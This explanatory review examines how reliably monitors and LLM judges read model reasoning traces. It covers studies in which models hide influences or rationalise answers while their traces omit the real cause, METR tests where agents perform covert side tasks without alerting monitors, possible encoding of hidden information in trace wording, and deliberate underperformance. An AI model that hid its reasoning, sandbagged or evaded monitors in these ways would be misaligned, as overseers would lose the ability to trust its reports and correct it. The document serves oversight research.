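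### Influences that leave no sign in the trace

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland compared two ways of influencing a model. They gave seven reasoning models tasks in which an irrelevant detail tended to change the answer. For example, someone choosing a flight might remark that one airline has been criticised for how it treats its workers, or a patient might mention that Mercury is in retrograde. In the implicit version, the detail was part of the context, while in the explicit version they instructed the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so.

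A GPT-5 monitor read the traces, or summaries for the Claude models, whose raw traces are not available. The researchers told it exactly which influence to look for, an advantage few real monitors have. The table shows how often it detected the influence when the model's behaviour had changed. The last column covers implicit cases with an added system prompt like one a developer might write to keep a model focused.

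| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with a prompt to stay focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% (75% for one model, Grok 3 Mini) | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models told to hide an influence often revealed it by discussing the instruction in their traces. Without such an instruction, models often explained their choice entirely by factors relevant to the task, such as price. On everyday choices, the prompt to stay focused cut detection to 5% but barely reduced how often the detail changed the answer, so it seems mainly to have removed signs of the influence from the traces.

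This test concerns faithfulness directly, but a miss can mean either that the trace contains no sign of the influence or that the monitor overlooked the sign or explained it away. On 120 cases, the monitor's verdicts matched blind human labels 88.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73, so a more careful reader would probably not have caught many more cases.

Some misses, however, do look like the monitor overrating a trace. Duzan and Stickland report that detection fell under added system prompts partly because some traces discussed the detail and then explicitly dismissed it. The model's behaviour had still changed, so the monitor apparently accepted the dismissal as true. A trace that mentions an irrelevant consideration and sets it aside reads as careful, which may make it more convincing than one that never mentions it.

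The monitor detected more cases when the model had to reason to use the detail. The researchers split the fact about an airline into a chain of statements about companies that contracted with one another, so the model had to connect them before it could object to the airline. For the everyday choices where this was possible, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%.

### Agreement between raters

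Raters who read the same text can miss the same unfaithful traces, so an automated faithfulness rating can be wrong even when it agrees with human ratings or a second judge. Researchers often cite such agreement to defend these ratings. If 30 of 100 traces are unfaithful and only 10 of those show any sign of it, two raters who each flag exactly those 10 agree perfectly (a kappa of 1), but both miss the other 20.

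Judges tend to agree when they can answer the question from the text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM judges to check whether a trace's conclusion matched the model's final answer. On two sets of questions about images, kappa between pairs of judges was 0.82 to 0.90. The researchers call this match faithfulness but say that the check doesn't test the model's internal decision-making. All the train traces that end in the model's own answer would pass, including those that leave out the note.

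Raters agree much less about whether a trace is grounded, even when they can see the evidence. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had six people rate traces about the positions of objects in photographs, and two people rated each of 198 traces. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the image supports the trace. Two people's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.44, and a person's correlated with the judge's at 0.49.

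Sousa and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This is a fair reply to the claim that people would do better, but matching people is weak evidence of accuracy when they agree so little. The people also looked at the photograph, whereas the judge had a list of its objects and their relations. In 56 cases the judge rated a trace low and the people rated it high. These traces were about as long as the ones the judge rated high but mentioned fewer spatial relations, so people may have accepted reasonable conclusions that the judge marked down for poor support.

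A second judge, GPT-5.6, ranked the nine tested models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.88) but was much stricter. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original judge rated the traces behind 26% of right answers as poorly grounded, while GPT-5.6 rated 59% that way. Two judges can therefore agree on which models are better and still disagree widely on how often a model's traces are sound.

Some evidence suggests that LLM judges reward surface resemblance when they rate groundedness. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), an LLM judge rated models' interpretations of what people had said. It gave top scores to some interpretations that echoed the topic but added little meaning, which human raters considered weak. It also marked down inferences for going beyond the literal wording, even though people accepted them. The study did not examine reasoning traces,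 and its comparison did not isolate style.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. In one trace, the model being assessed argued that null characters inside text would make a program set aside too little memory. All three judges accepted this argument. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

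Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For one of those models, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's kappa with either human reviewer was about 0.15, while the two reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.56. The jury labeled 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses accurately, but labeling them all correct would have been accurate for 53%. Under a stricter rubric, the jury called almost nothing correct, so the change mainly raised its threshold for calling an analysis correct. All of these verdicts were about whether an analysis was correct, not whether it was faithful.

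### Changing only the style

No published experiment appears to have changed only the style of a trace and then measured how faithful readers believe it to be. Tu and colleagues came close to that manipulation by disrupting the coherence of traces, but they recorded whether judges accepted the answers. Palod and colleagues used a measure nearer to faithfulness, asking people whether an explanation had helped them understand how a model reached its answer, but their explanations differed in content as well as in polish.

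*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) controls content best, by comparing verbose and concise traces that express the same reasoning. Some pairs are a model's own attempts that followed the same plan, and others are rewrites of a single trace with its calculations held fixed. But the paper measures whether the model's answer is right, and nobody rated the traces for faithfulness.

We therefore don't know how much polish alone raises judgments of faithfulness. The near-chance result for perplexity in FaithCoT-Bench doesn't answer this, because readers may rely on fluency even if it is a poor cue.

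## Does paraphrasing a trace or hiding its style help?

If polished wording sways a monitor, a developer could have a second model, the paraphraser, rewrite the trace in neutral wording and show the monitor only the rewrite. This is like marking typed copies of exam essays so that handwriting can't affect the grade.

### The train trace in neutral words

Here is what a careful paraphraser might make of the polished train trace:

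> The model writes that the journey takes 150/60 = 2.25 hours and that 14:40 plus 2 hours 15 minutes is 16:55. It also writes that it verified both calculations, but it shows no check.

The paraphrase removes the headings, the bold type and words like "exactly", but it keeps the false division. A traveller who checks the arithmetic may find the error sooner than in the original. Paraphrasing can't restore the colleague's note, which was never in the trace, so it doesn't help an auditor find out where 16:55 came from. At most, it stops a monitor from giving the trace extra credit for its style.

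The words "the model writes that" matter because they mark what follows as a claim in the trace. A paraphraser that wrote "the model worked out the arrival time" would present that claim as a fact about the model, and it would be wrong, since the model took the time from the note.

Rewriting a trace in a neutral style may help only a little, even for judgments of correctness, because the rewrite keeps the trace's reasons. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, plain reasons misled LLM judges about as much as persuasive ones.

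### Paraphrasing as a test for hidden information

Researchers began paraphrasing traces to test whether models store information in their exact wording, not to reduce the bias that fluency causes. A model might, for instance, use a numbered list to mean one thing and a bulleted list to mean another, then draw on that information later in the trace. A human reader would see only ordinary reasoning.

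In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the exact wording of a trace carries information that the model needs. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they had a language model reword the beginning of a trace, then let the original model continue from the new wording to an answer. The paraphraser did not see the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. Accuracy should have fallen if the original model needed the exact wording, but it barely changed.

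In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematical reasoning traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A base model trained on the paraphrases reached nearly the same accuracy as one trained on the originals.

Such a code would survive a paraphraser that always swapped numbered and bulleted lists. To allow for this, an estimate in the discussion of the post assumes that the paraphrases broke only a fifth of any code. Even then, hidden information would account for about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50.

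Both experiments changed what the answering model read or learned from, then measured its answers. Neither tested whether monitors judge more accurately when they read paraphrased traces, so the results don't show that paraphrasing protects monitors from persuasive style. They do suggest that rewording can preserve most of what a model needs to reach its answer. But a paraphrase could drop other details that a monitor may need, such as a hedge or a passing mention of a colleague, without lowering the model's accuracy.

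The problem with the lists also applies to style. If a paraphraser makes all the traces plainer but leaves some more polished than others, a monitor can still prefer the more polished ones.

### Mistakes a paraphraser can make

Published examples show that paraphrasing can easily change a trace's content. In one from Lanham and colleagues, the model concludes in the original trace that being waves is the only similarity between light and sound, and picks answer C. The paraphrase omits both the word "only" and the choice of answer. It also changes the statement that sound travels through matter to the stronger claim that sound requires matter, which is true but may come from the paraphraser's own knowledge.

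In an example from Roger's post, the model correctly calculates the displacements between three corners of a rectangle, then writes that it was making the problem too complicated. The paraphrase changes that remark to "This is wrong." A monitor that read only the paraphrase might flag correct work, which would raise the false alarm rate.

Other changes would raise the false acceptance rate. A paraphraser that can divide may write "2.5 hours" where the train trace has "2.25 hours", removing the error before the monitor sees it. Hiding the question from the paraphraser, as Lanham and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because it can tell that 150/60 is not 2.25 without seeing the question. A paraphraser may also polish a clumsy trace because language models tend to write smoothly.

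Hedges are harder to deal with because removing them could remove useful evidence. A neutral rewrite of "roughly 2.25 hours, though I'm not sure" might keep only the number. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the tone matched the model's confidence. Whether a developer should keep hedges depends on how well they predict the model's errors.

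The original's persuasive wording may also influence the paraphraser, which has to read it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored mathematical solutions. When it had to explain its reasoning before scoring, its explanation often repeated the solution's persuasive language, and the scores tended to rise further. A paraphraser could similarly repeat "verified" as an established fact.

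It is unclear how often rewriting damages content. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model reword pairs of answers to change features such as tone, length or formatting. A stronger model then checked whether the better answer was still better. Depending on the feature, this check removed 21% to 42% of the pairs. It also removed 35% and 41% of the pairs in which the researchers had only added a statement of the author's gender or race. Such a statement leaves the answer intact, so many pairs were probably removed because the checking model disagreed with the original human ratings.

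### Reasoning summaries

Many people already read paraphrased reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries instead of raw traces, and Anthropic offers summaries as one display option, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation that May.

Little is known about how accurate these summaries are. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that they were much shorter than the reasoning they summarized, and that one covered only the formatting of the answer and none of the mathematics. These findings don't establish how often such omissions happen.

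Readers who only want to know whether an answer is right may lose little from reading a summary instead of the full trace. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people with summaries did about as well as people with full traces, although the groups were small. Summaries are riskier for an auditor. A remark about a colleague's note may look irrelevant to a calculation about a train, so a summariser could easily cut it. If a monitor finds no such remark in the summary, it can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

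### Lists of claims

A developer could show the monitor a list of claims instead of the prose. The train trace would become "duration = 150/60", "150/60 = 2.25 hours" and "14:40 + 2 h 15 min = 16:55". The plain and polished versions would give the same list, except for the claim that the model checked its work.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for building such lists from traces about puzzles. One has a model add claims missing from a draft list, and another has it delete claims that no sentence in the trace contains. The deletion step should catch some repairs, since "150/60 = 2.5" appears nowhere in the train trace.

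*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used claim extraction to check decisions made under written rules. In one example, two traces correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline even though a valid waiver excused it, while the other recognises the waiver and gives lack of coverage as the reason. A model extracts the stated reasons from each trace, under instructions not to fill gaps or correct errors. It doesn't see the separately reported decision, so it can't work backwards from the decision to the reasons. An ordinary program then compares the extracted reasons with those the rules require.

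The resulting labels matched those of human reviewers on 87% of responses. Using the human labels instead changed the share of correct answers with incomplete reasons by less than two percentage points on each task, so the extraction mistakes seem to have been about equally common in both directions.

By these labels, an average of 40% of correct answers came with incomplete reasons. The best of 18 existing LLM judges and reward models detected this from the responses only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57 against 0.5. The program had a list of the required reasons and the judges did not, so this result doesn't show that a list of claims is better than prose. Testing that would require giving the same judge the trace in one condition and the extracted claims in another.

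Their labels also measure completeness, not faithfulness.

### Standard formats and equal length

The closest thing to a direct test of style removal comes from school mathematics. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from an expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of students' solutions, but on only 12.8% of language models' solutions to the same problems. Students write less neatly than models, so style could have explained the gap.

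To test whether style caused the judge's errors, the researchers rewrote 72 student solutions that the judge had marked inaccurately, using a standard format but keeping the logic. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them and matched the expert exactly on 2. Style therefore seems to explain few of these errors. Some of the eight improvements may be due to chance, since marking the original solutions again might also have moved some marks closer to the expert's.

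The experiment leaves the two error rates unknown. It combines marks that were too high with marks that were too low. It also includes no solutions that the judge had marked correctly, so it can't show whether rewriting turns correct verdicts into wrong ones. The rewriting made untidy human work neater, whereas a developer worried about fluency would want to make neat work plainer.

Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the students' faulty steps were to a small language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictability score fell from 0.11 to 0.06 after rewriting, while errors by language models scored 0.33. Rewriting made the steps look more standard to a person, but it made them less predictable to the model. If predictability is what sways a judge, a rewrite that only looks neutral may not help.

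A developer could also require every rewrite to have the same length. This would remove length as a cue, but the paraphraser would have to pad short traces and cut long ones, and might cut a sentence that an auditor needs.

Rankings of models allow a statistical correction instead. The length correction described earlier can include other features:

P(judge prefers the new model's answer) = σ(a + b₁ × Δlength + b₂ × Δheadings + b₃ × Δlists)

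Each feature has its own Δ and b, and setting every Δ to zero gives the ranking expected if the answers looked alike. As with length, a monitor can't use the correction to decide whether to accept a particular trace.

### Instructions to ignore style

The easiest approach is to leave the text unchanged and tell the monitor to ignore its style. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried this with three recent judges on 500 pairs of answers for each cue. They rewrote the wrong answer in each pair to include the cue and the right answer to omit it. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

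| Judge | Confident tone, without → with warning | Neat formatting, without → with warning | Made-up citations, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% → 99.0% | 97.6% → 96.8% | 78.8% → 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% → 96.0% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% → 96.4% | 91.2% → 90.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

Warnings helped a lot against made-up citations and somewhat against confident tone, except for Claude, which had almost no room to improve. They did not help with formatting, where accuracy fell slightly, by only two to four pairs. Asking the judges to criticise their first verdict for bias and then decide again worked better for formatting, raising accuracy to between 95.6% and 98.4%.

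These gains are hard to interpret because the wrong answer was always the one that sounded more confident. A judge that always chose the less confident answer would score 100%, so the experiment can't distinguish a judge that ignores confidence from one that has learned to distrust it. The second kind would reject sound answers that happen to be well written.

Hwang and colleagues found that telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. They tested only one older judge on one set of problems, and every solution contained an error, so they also could not measure the false alarm rate. Persuasion had little effect on this judge. It already gave the flawed solutions an average of 3.57 out of 5 without persuasion, and no single technique raised that by more than 2%.

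Step-by-step reasoning made persuasion more effective in that experiment, but Soumik found that it weakened a preference for formatted text. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of the same pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging but did not test this.

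### Training a judge to resist style

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had a misleading cue, such as length, confident tone or attractive formatting. Some of the cues had nothing to do with style. The table compares accuracy on the original pairs with accuracy after the researchers introduced the cues, mostly by adding them to the worse answer.

| Judge | Training | Original pairs | Pairs with misleading cues |
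|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | With misleading cues | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores only | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores only | With misleading cues | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores only | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores only | With misleading cues | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Before this training, the cues lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Afterwards, all three judges did better with the cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well either way, so these judges may have learned to treat a confident tone or neat formatting as a sign of a bad answer. Unkelbach's participants learned something similar when easy-to-read statements in training were always false.

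Another possible explanation is that filtering may have made the pairs easier to judge, because the researchers kept only those in which a strong model still preferred the better answer after the cues were added. Testing the trained judges on pairs in which the better answer has the cue would show whether the training had replaced one bias with its opposite, in which case accuracy would fall.

### A direct test of paraphrasing

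No published experiment appears to have tested whether paraphrasing traces reduces fluency bias in a monitor. To test this, an experimenter would take sound traces and copies with a planted error, write each in a plain and a polished version, and show monitors either that version or a paraphrase of it. Each monitor should see a given problem in only one of the eight resulting conditions.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a useful standard for judging the result. If a change T preserves the facts and logic of a text x, an unbiased judge's expected score s should stay the same:

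E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

The experimenter should measure the effect of polish on scores separately for sound and flawed traces. If polish raised scores for flawed traces and lowered them equally for sound ones, the average score would not change, even though the judge had become worse at telling them apart.

The table uses the invented monitor from earlier to show what paraphrasing might do. G is again the share of sound traces it accepts, and B is the share of flawed traces it accepts.

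| Invented case | Plain traces: G, B | Polished traces: G, B | d′ (plain, polished) | c (plain, polished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 70%, 30% | 85%, 50% | 1.05, 1.04 | 0, −0.52 |
| Paraphrasing removes the polish | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 1.05, 1.05 | 0, 0 |
| Paraphrasing polishes everything | 85%, 50% | 85%, 50% | 1.04, 1.04 | −0.52, −0.52 |
| Paraphrasing removes the polish but repairs a fifth of the errors | 70%, 38% | 70%, 38% | 0.83, 0.83 | −0.11, −0.11 |

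In all three paraphrased cases, the monitor treats plain and polished traces alike. An experimenter who checked only for equal treatment would count all three as successes, even though the monitor accepts half of all flawed traces when paraphrasing makes every trace polished. When paraphrasing repairs errors, the monitor is less able to tell flawed traces from sound ones, because a repaired trace looks as good as a sound one.

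For the same reason, an experimenter who is testing paraphrasing must keep the traces in which the paraphraser removed the planted error, and count them as failures. Zhou and colleagues were right to filter their rewritten pairs, because they wanted clean test material.

The experiment would need about 350 flawed traces in each condition to detect a fall in false acceptances from 40% to 30% with 80% power, assuming the judgments are independent. Collecting that many judgments is easy with LLM judges but expensive with people.

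A second version could test judgments of faithfulness. The experimenter would plant a hint, as Young did, and collect traces from models that switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Monitors would then say what they think led each model to its answer. They can't detect the hint from these traces, but polished writing shouldn't make them more willing to believe the stated reasoning. If it does, and a paraphrase removes the difference, then paraphrasing would have made monitors overrate faithfulness less without revealing anything about the hint.

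## Which checks do not depend on how the trace reads?

A monitor that never sees a trace can't be misled by its wording, so a developer could withhold the trace and have the monitor judge the answer against the question. This would matter little to a traveller but a great deal to an auditor because, as Nwadike and colleagues argue, a final answer alone gives little help in diagnosing the process that produced it.

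*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal reason to start with the answer. Take a property that lies in the output, such as whether the answer is wrong. The best possible monitor of the output is then at least as accurate as the best possible monitor that sees only the question and the trace. The gap between them depends on this quantity:

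I(Y; O | X, Z)

Once a monitor knows the prompt X and the trace Z, the output O may still give information about the property Y. This remaining information is zero if the trace already states the answer, as the train traces do. But this result applies to ideal monitors, which use everything the text contains. A real monitor that can't divide 150 by 60 might learn from a trace or be misled by it.

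### Judging the answer twice

In a two-pass check, the monitor first sees only the question and the answer and records a verdict. It then reads the trace and gives a second verdict. A person or a stronger model reviews every case in which the verdict changed from "bad" to "good", finds the claim that changed it, and tests that claim independently. For example, if a monitor rejects the answer 16:55 but accepts it after reading "150/60 = 2.25 hours", the reviewer can check the division with a calculator and find that the result is 2.5.

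Howe and Carroll counted such reversals when they measured how often a trace led a small monitor to drop a correct objection. The number of reversals to review depends on the monitor. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, traces raised one small judge's acceptance rate from 63% to 91%, so at least 28 of every 100 verdicts must have changed from "bad" to "good". A developer with that many cases to review might do better to buy a stronger monitor.

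A reversal may be correct. People in Palod and colleagues' exam study accepted more right answers when they could read the trace, so a rule that ignored every favourable second verdict would lose that benefit. A change from "good" to "bad" needs no special suspicion, because the trace may have revealed something, such as a remark that the time came from a colleague.

The check examines reversals, so it misses cases where the monitor finds 16:55 reasonable at first sight. It also misses the model that copies the correct time from the note, which passes both times however misleading its trace.

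### What a monitor misses without the trace

Monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read traces, which is the best reason to read them. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI agents had a main task, such as looking up election figures on Wikipedia, and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could see it.

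Since the false alarm rate was the same in both conditions, the monitors can't have caught more merely by becoming stricter. If we treat the averages as a single monitor's, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5. When GPT-5 was the monitor, it tended to miss runs in which the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write a short answer in a file of notes.

The experiment was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. Access to the reasoning made much less difference when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors caught it very often from its actions alone. METR also did not try to get the agents to conceal their reasoning. The 28-point gain therefore shows how much a fairly candid trace helps monitors, and a persuasive one could help less.

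Traces also reveal influences on ordinary answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which models followed a planted hint to a wrong answer, and searched the trace and the user-visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
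| Neither | 11.8% |

The answer contained such words in about a third of these cases, and either the answer or the trace did in 88%. The difference varied greatly by model. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, none of 819 answers contained them, although 93% of its traces did. The search also counted common words like "source" and "pattern", so some matches may have had nothing to do with the hint. A trace can also mention a hint without saying that the model relied on it.

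OpenAI reports that monitors that see GPT-6 Astra's traces still do substantially better than monitors that see only its actions, even though these traces reveal less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actions and answers reveal more than Sol's did. For example, when a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, the influence was hard to detect in the traces, but the answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the trace would have missed some of those admissions.

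How much a developer loses by withholding traces also depends on the misbehaviour. OpenAI expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing a trace. It is much harder to tell from actions alone whether a model deliberately did badly on a test or lacked the ability to do better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly says that an agent's commands, edits and test results may show that it did something invalid without showing whether it knew it was exploiting a weak test.

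Davies and Bearman want developers to report how well monitors perform when given only actions, only traces, or both, and to include a scenario in which the trace contains biased reasoning. That scenario matters because an average gain across all tests could hide worse performance on the traces most likely to persuade monitors.

### Checking claims against evidence

A monitor can read a trace and still avoid relying on how it sounds, if it compares each claim with something outside the trace. Here is how that might go for the polished train trace:

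| Claim | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The train travels 150 km at 60 km/h | The question | Supported |
| 150/60 = 2.25 hours | A calculator | False, since it is 2.5 |
| 14:40 plus 2 hours 15 minutes is 16:55 | A calculator | True |
| The model verified both calculations | The log of tools it used | No check on record |

The headings and confident tone do not affect any of these results. The last one is inconclusive, because a model can check a sum without using a tool. A log is more informative for a programming agent, because a monitor can compare the trace's claim that all tests passed with the test output.

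This method catches false and unsupported claims, and often wrong answers. It can't catch an omission unless somebody asks what is missing, as Park and colleagues did when they gave their LLM judge definitions of the errors. It also can't show that a trace is faithful, because a copied 17:10 would pass if the calculation shown with it were correct.

People don't always use evidence when they have it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources and explanations change how much people rely on wrong answers. Each of 308 adults in the United States saw eight yes-or-no style questions with answers from an AI, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had generated each explanation to support a given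 answer, so the explanations were justifications and not reasoning traces.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates. Without sources, d′ is negative, so people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. Sources made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still only slightly better than chance.

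Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and when sources were available, people clicked on them about a quarter of the time. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but people who clicked while looking at a wrong answer still accepted it in 63% of cases, compared with 76% for those who did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

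Contradictions inside an explanation had a similar effect. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A program that divided the two figures would have got about half and rejected the claim. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

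These results concern whether people accept an answer. Kim and colleagues touched on faithfulness in a smaller study before the experiment, in which they watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine participants took at least some responses as a fairly faithful account of how the system had reached its answer. Several pointed to the step-by-step form, and two pointed to citations. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea. Sources may therefore help people judge an answer but also make some of them too confident that the response shows how the system reached it.

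### A trace designed for checking

A developer could also rebuild the trace so that each claim is easier to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write solutions to school mathematics problems as a series of self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a premise to see which earlier steps it depended on, and could correct a faulty step and have the model redo everything after it.

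The study compared this format with ordinary step-by-step traces. Each of the 80 participants judged two right and two wrong answers and tried to correct any they thought were wrong.

| Measure | User-centred traces (37 people) | Ordinary traces (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one wrong answer | 13 | 24 |
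| Wrong answers corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the user-centred traces significantly easier to use and more useful than the ordinary ones. They were somewhat worse at judging and correcting answers with them, but neither of these differences was significant. Schröppel suggests that the length of the user-centred traces, about three times that of the ordinary ones, may have offset their benefits.

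The published figures also bound the false acceptance rate. With user-centred traces, only 13 of 37 people spotted any wrong answer, so the group accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers it saw. By similar arithmetic, the other group accepted at most 64%. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, a format designed to help people check a trace made them feel more capable while they accepted more wrong answers, which is what one would fear from anything that makes a trace easier to read.

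### Deleting the colleague's note

None of the checks so far can show that the note supplied the answer. To show that, an experimenter has to change something and run the model again.

Suppose the model answers the train question 100 times with the colleague's note in the prompt and 100 times without it. With the note, it answers 16:55 in 80 runs. Without it, it makes the same mistake in only 10. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call the difference between these rates the total effect:

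TE = P(16:55 | note) − P(16:55 | no note) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.875, so the note caused at least 87.5% of the 16:55 answers in the runs that included it. If almost none of the traces for those answers mention the note, most of them are unfaithful, however well they are written.

Such a comparison can reveal influences that a careful reader would miss, as it did with the irrelevant remarks in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*.

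The test also can't show whether the note caused any single answer, because some of the 80 wrong answers would have occurred anyway. Someone has to suspect the note before running the test. And the test works poorly when the note gives the right answer. If the note gives the correct time, 17:10, the model might answer 17:10 in 98 runs with the note and 90 without it. The share of answers guaranteed to depend on the note is then only 8 in 98, even if the model copied the time in nearly every run. Changing the note to a false time, such as 17:40, would reveal more. If most answers moved to 17:40, the model clearly follows such notes, and its neat calculation of 17:10 would deserve less trust.

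### Cutting or corrupting the trace

An experimenter can also change the trace instead of the prompt. They can stop it after "150/60 =" and ask for the answer at once. If the model still says 16:55, it may not have needed the rest. They can also change "2.25 hours" to "3.25 hours" and let the model continue. A model that uses its written calculation should now answer 17:55, while one that took its answer from the note will probably still answer 16:55.

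*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* used the first method. When the researchers cut a trace at a step they had classified as confabulated, the cut preserved or improved the answer more often than a cut at a comparable step in the same trace. This suggests that many of the confabulated steps came after the model had settled on its answer.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though, because the model may have noticed the planted "3.25" and corrected it, or worked out the journey time again from the question. Capable models may also manage without a trace they would normally use. OpenAI found that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in text, so cutting its traces short may be weaker evidence of how it usually works.

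A changed answer is also ambiguous. Suppose the note leads the model to write "2.25" so that the sum comes out at 16:55, and the model then actually adds 2.25 hours to 14:40. Corrupting the number would change the answer, so the trace would look like a true record of the work, but it would still omit the reason for the number. Only deleting the note would expose that omission. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this general kind, in which a model needs its trace to reach the answer but the trace leaves out a key influence.

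Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests. Planting hints reveals rationalisation, interfering with the trace shows whether the model relies on it, and paraphrasing the trace can reveal information hidden in its exact wording. They found that no leading developer reports results for the full set.

Researchers are also trying to monitor models without reading the trace. *Catching rationalization in the act (2026)* compares an LLM monitor with a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of rationalisation. The study still uses a counterfactual definition, counting an answer as motivated by a hint if the model would probably not have given it without the hint.

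### Costs and false alarms

The entries below follow from how each check works, since the studies described here did not run them all on the same traces.

| Check | Cost | Wrong answer | Ungrounded claim | Unfaithful trace | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer alone | Low | If the monitor can solve the problem | No | No | Right answers that the monitor can't confirm |
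| Judge in two passes | Two verdicts, plus a review of reversals | If the first verdict is "bad" | If it caused a reversal | No | Reviewers who distrust every reversal |
| Check claims against evidence | Low for sums, high for long documents | Often | Yes | No | True claims with no source at hand |
| Delete a suspected influence | Many runs | No | No | For that influence, across many runs | Chance differences between runs |
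| Cut or corrupt the trace | Many runs | No | No | Some unused steps | Steps the model used but could do without |

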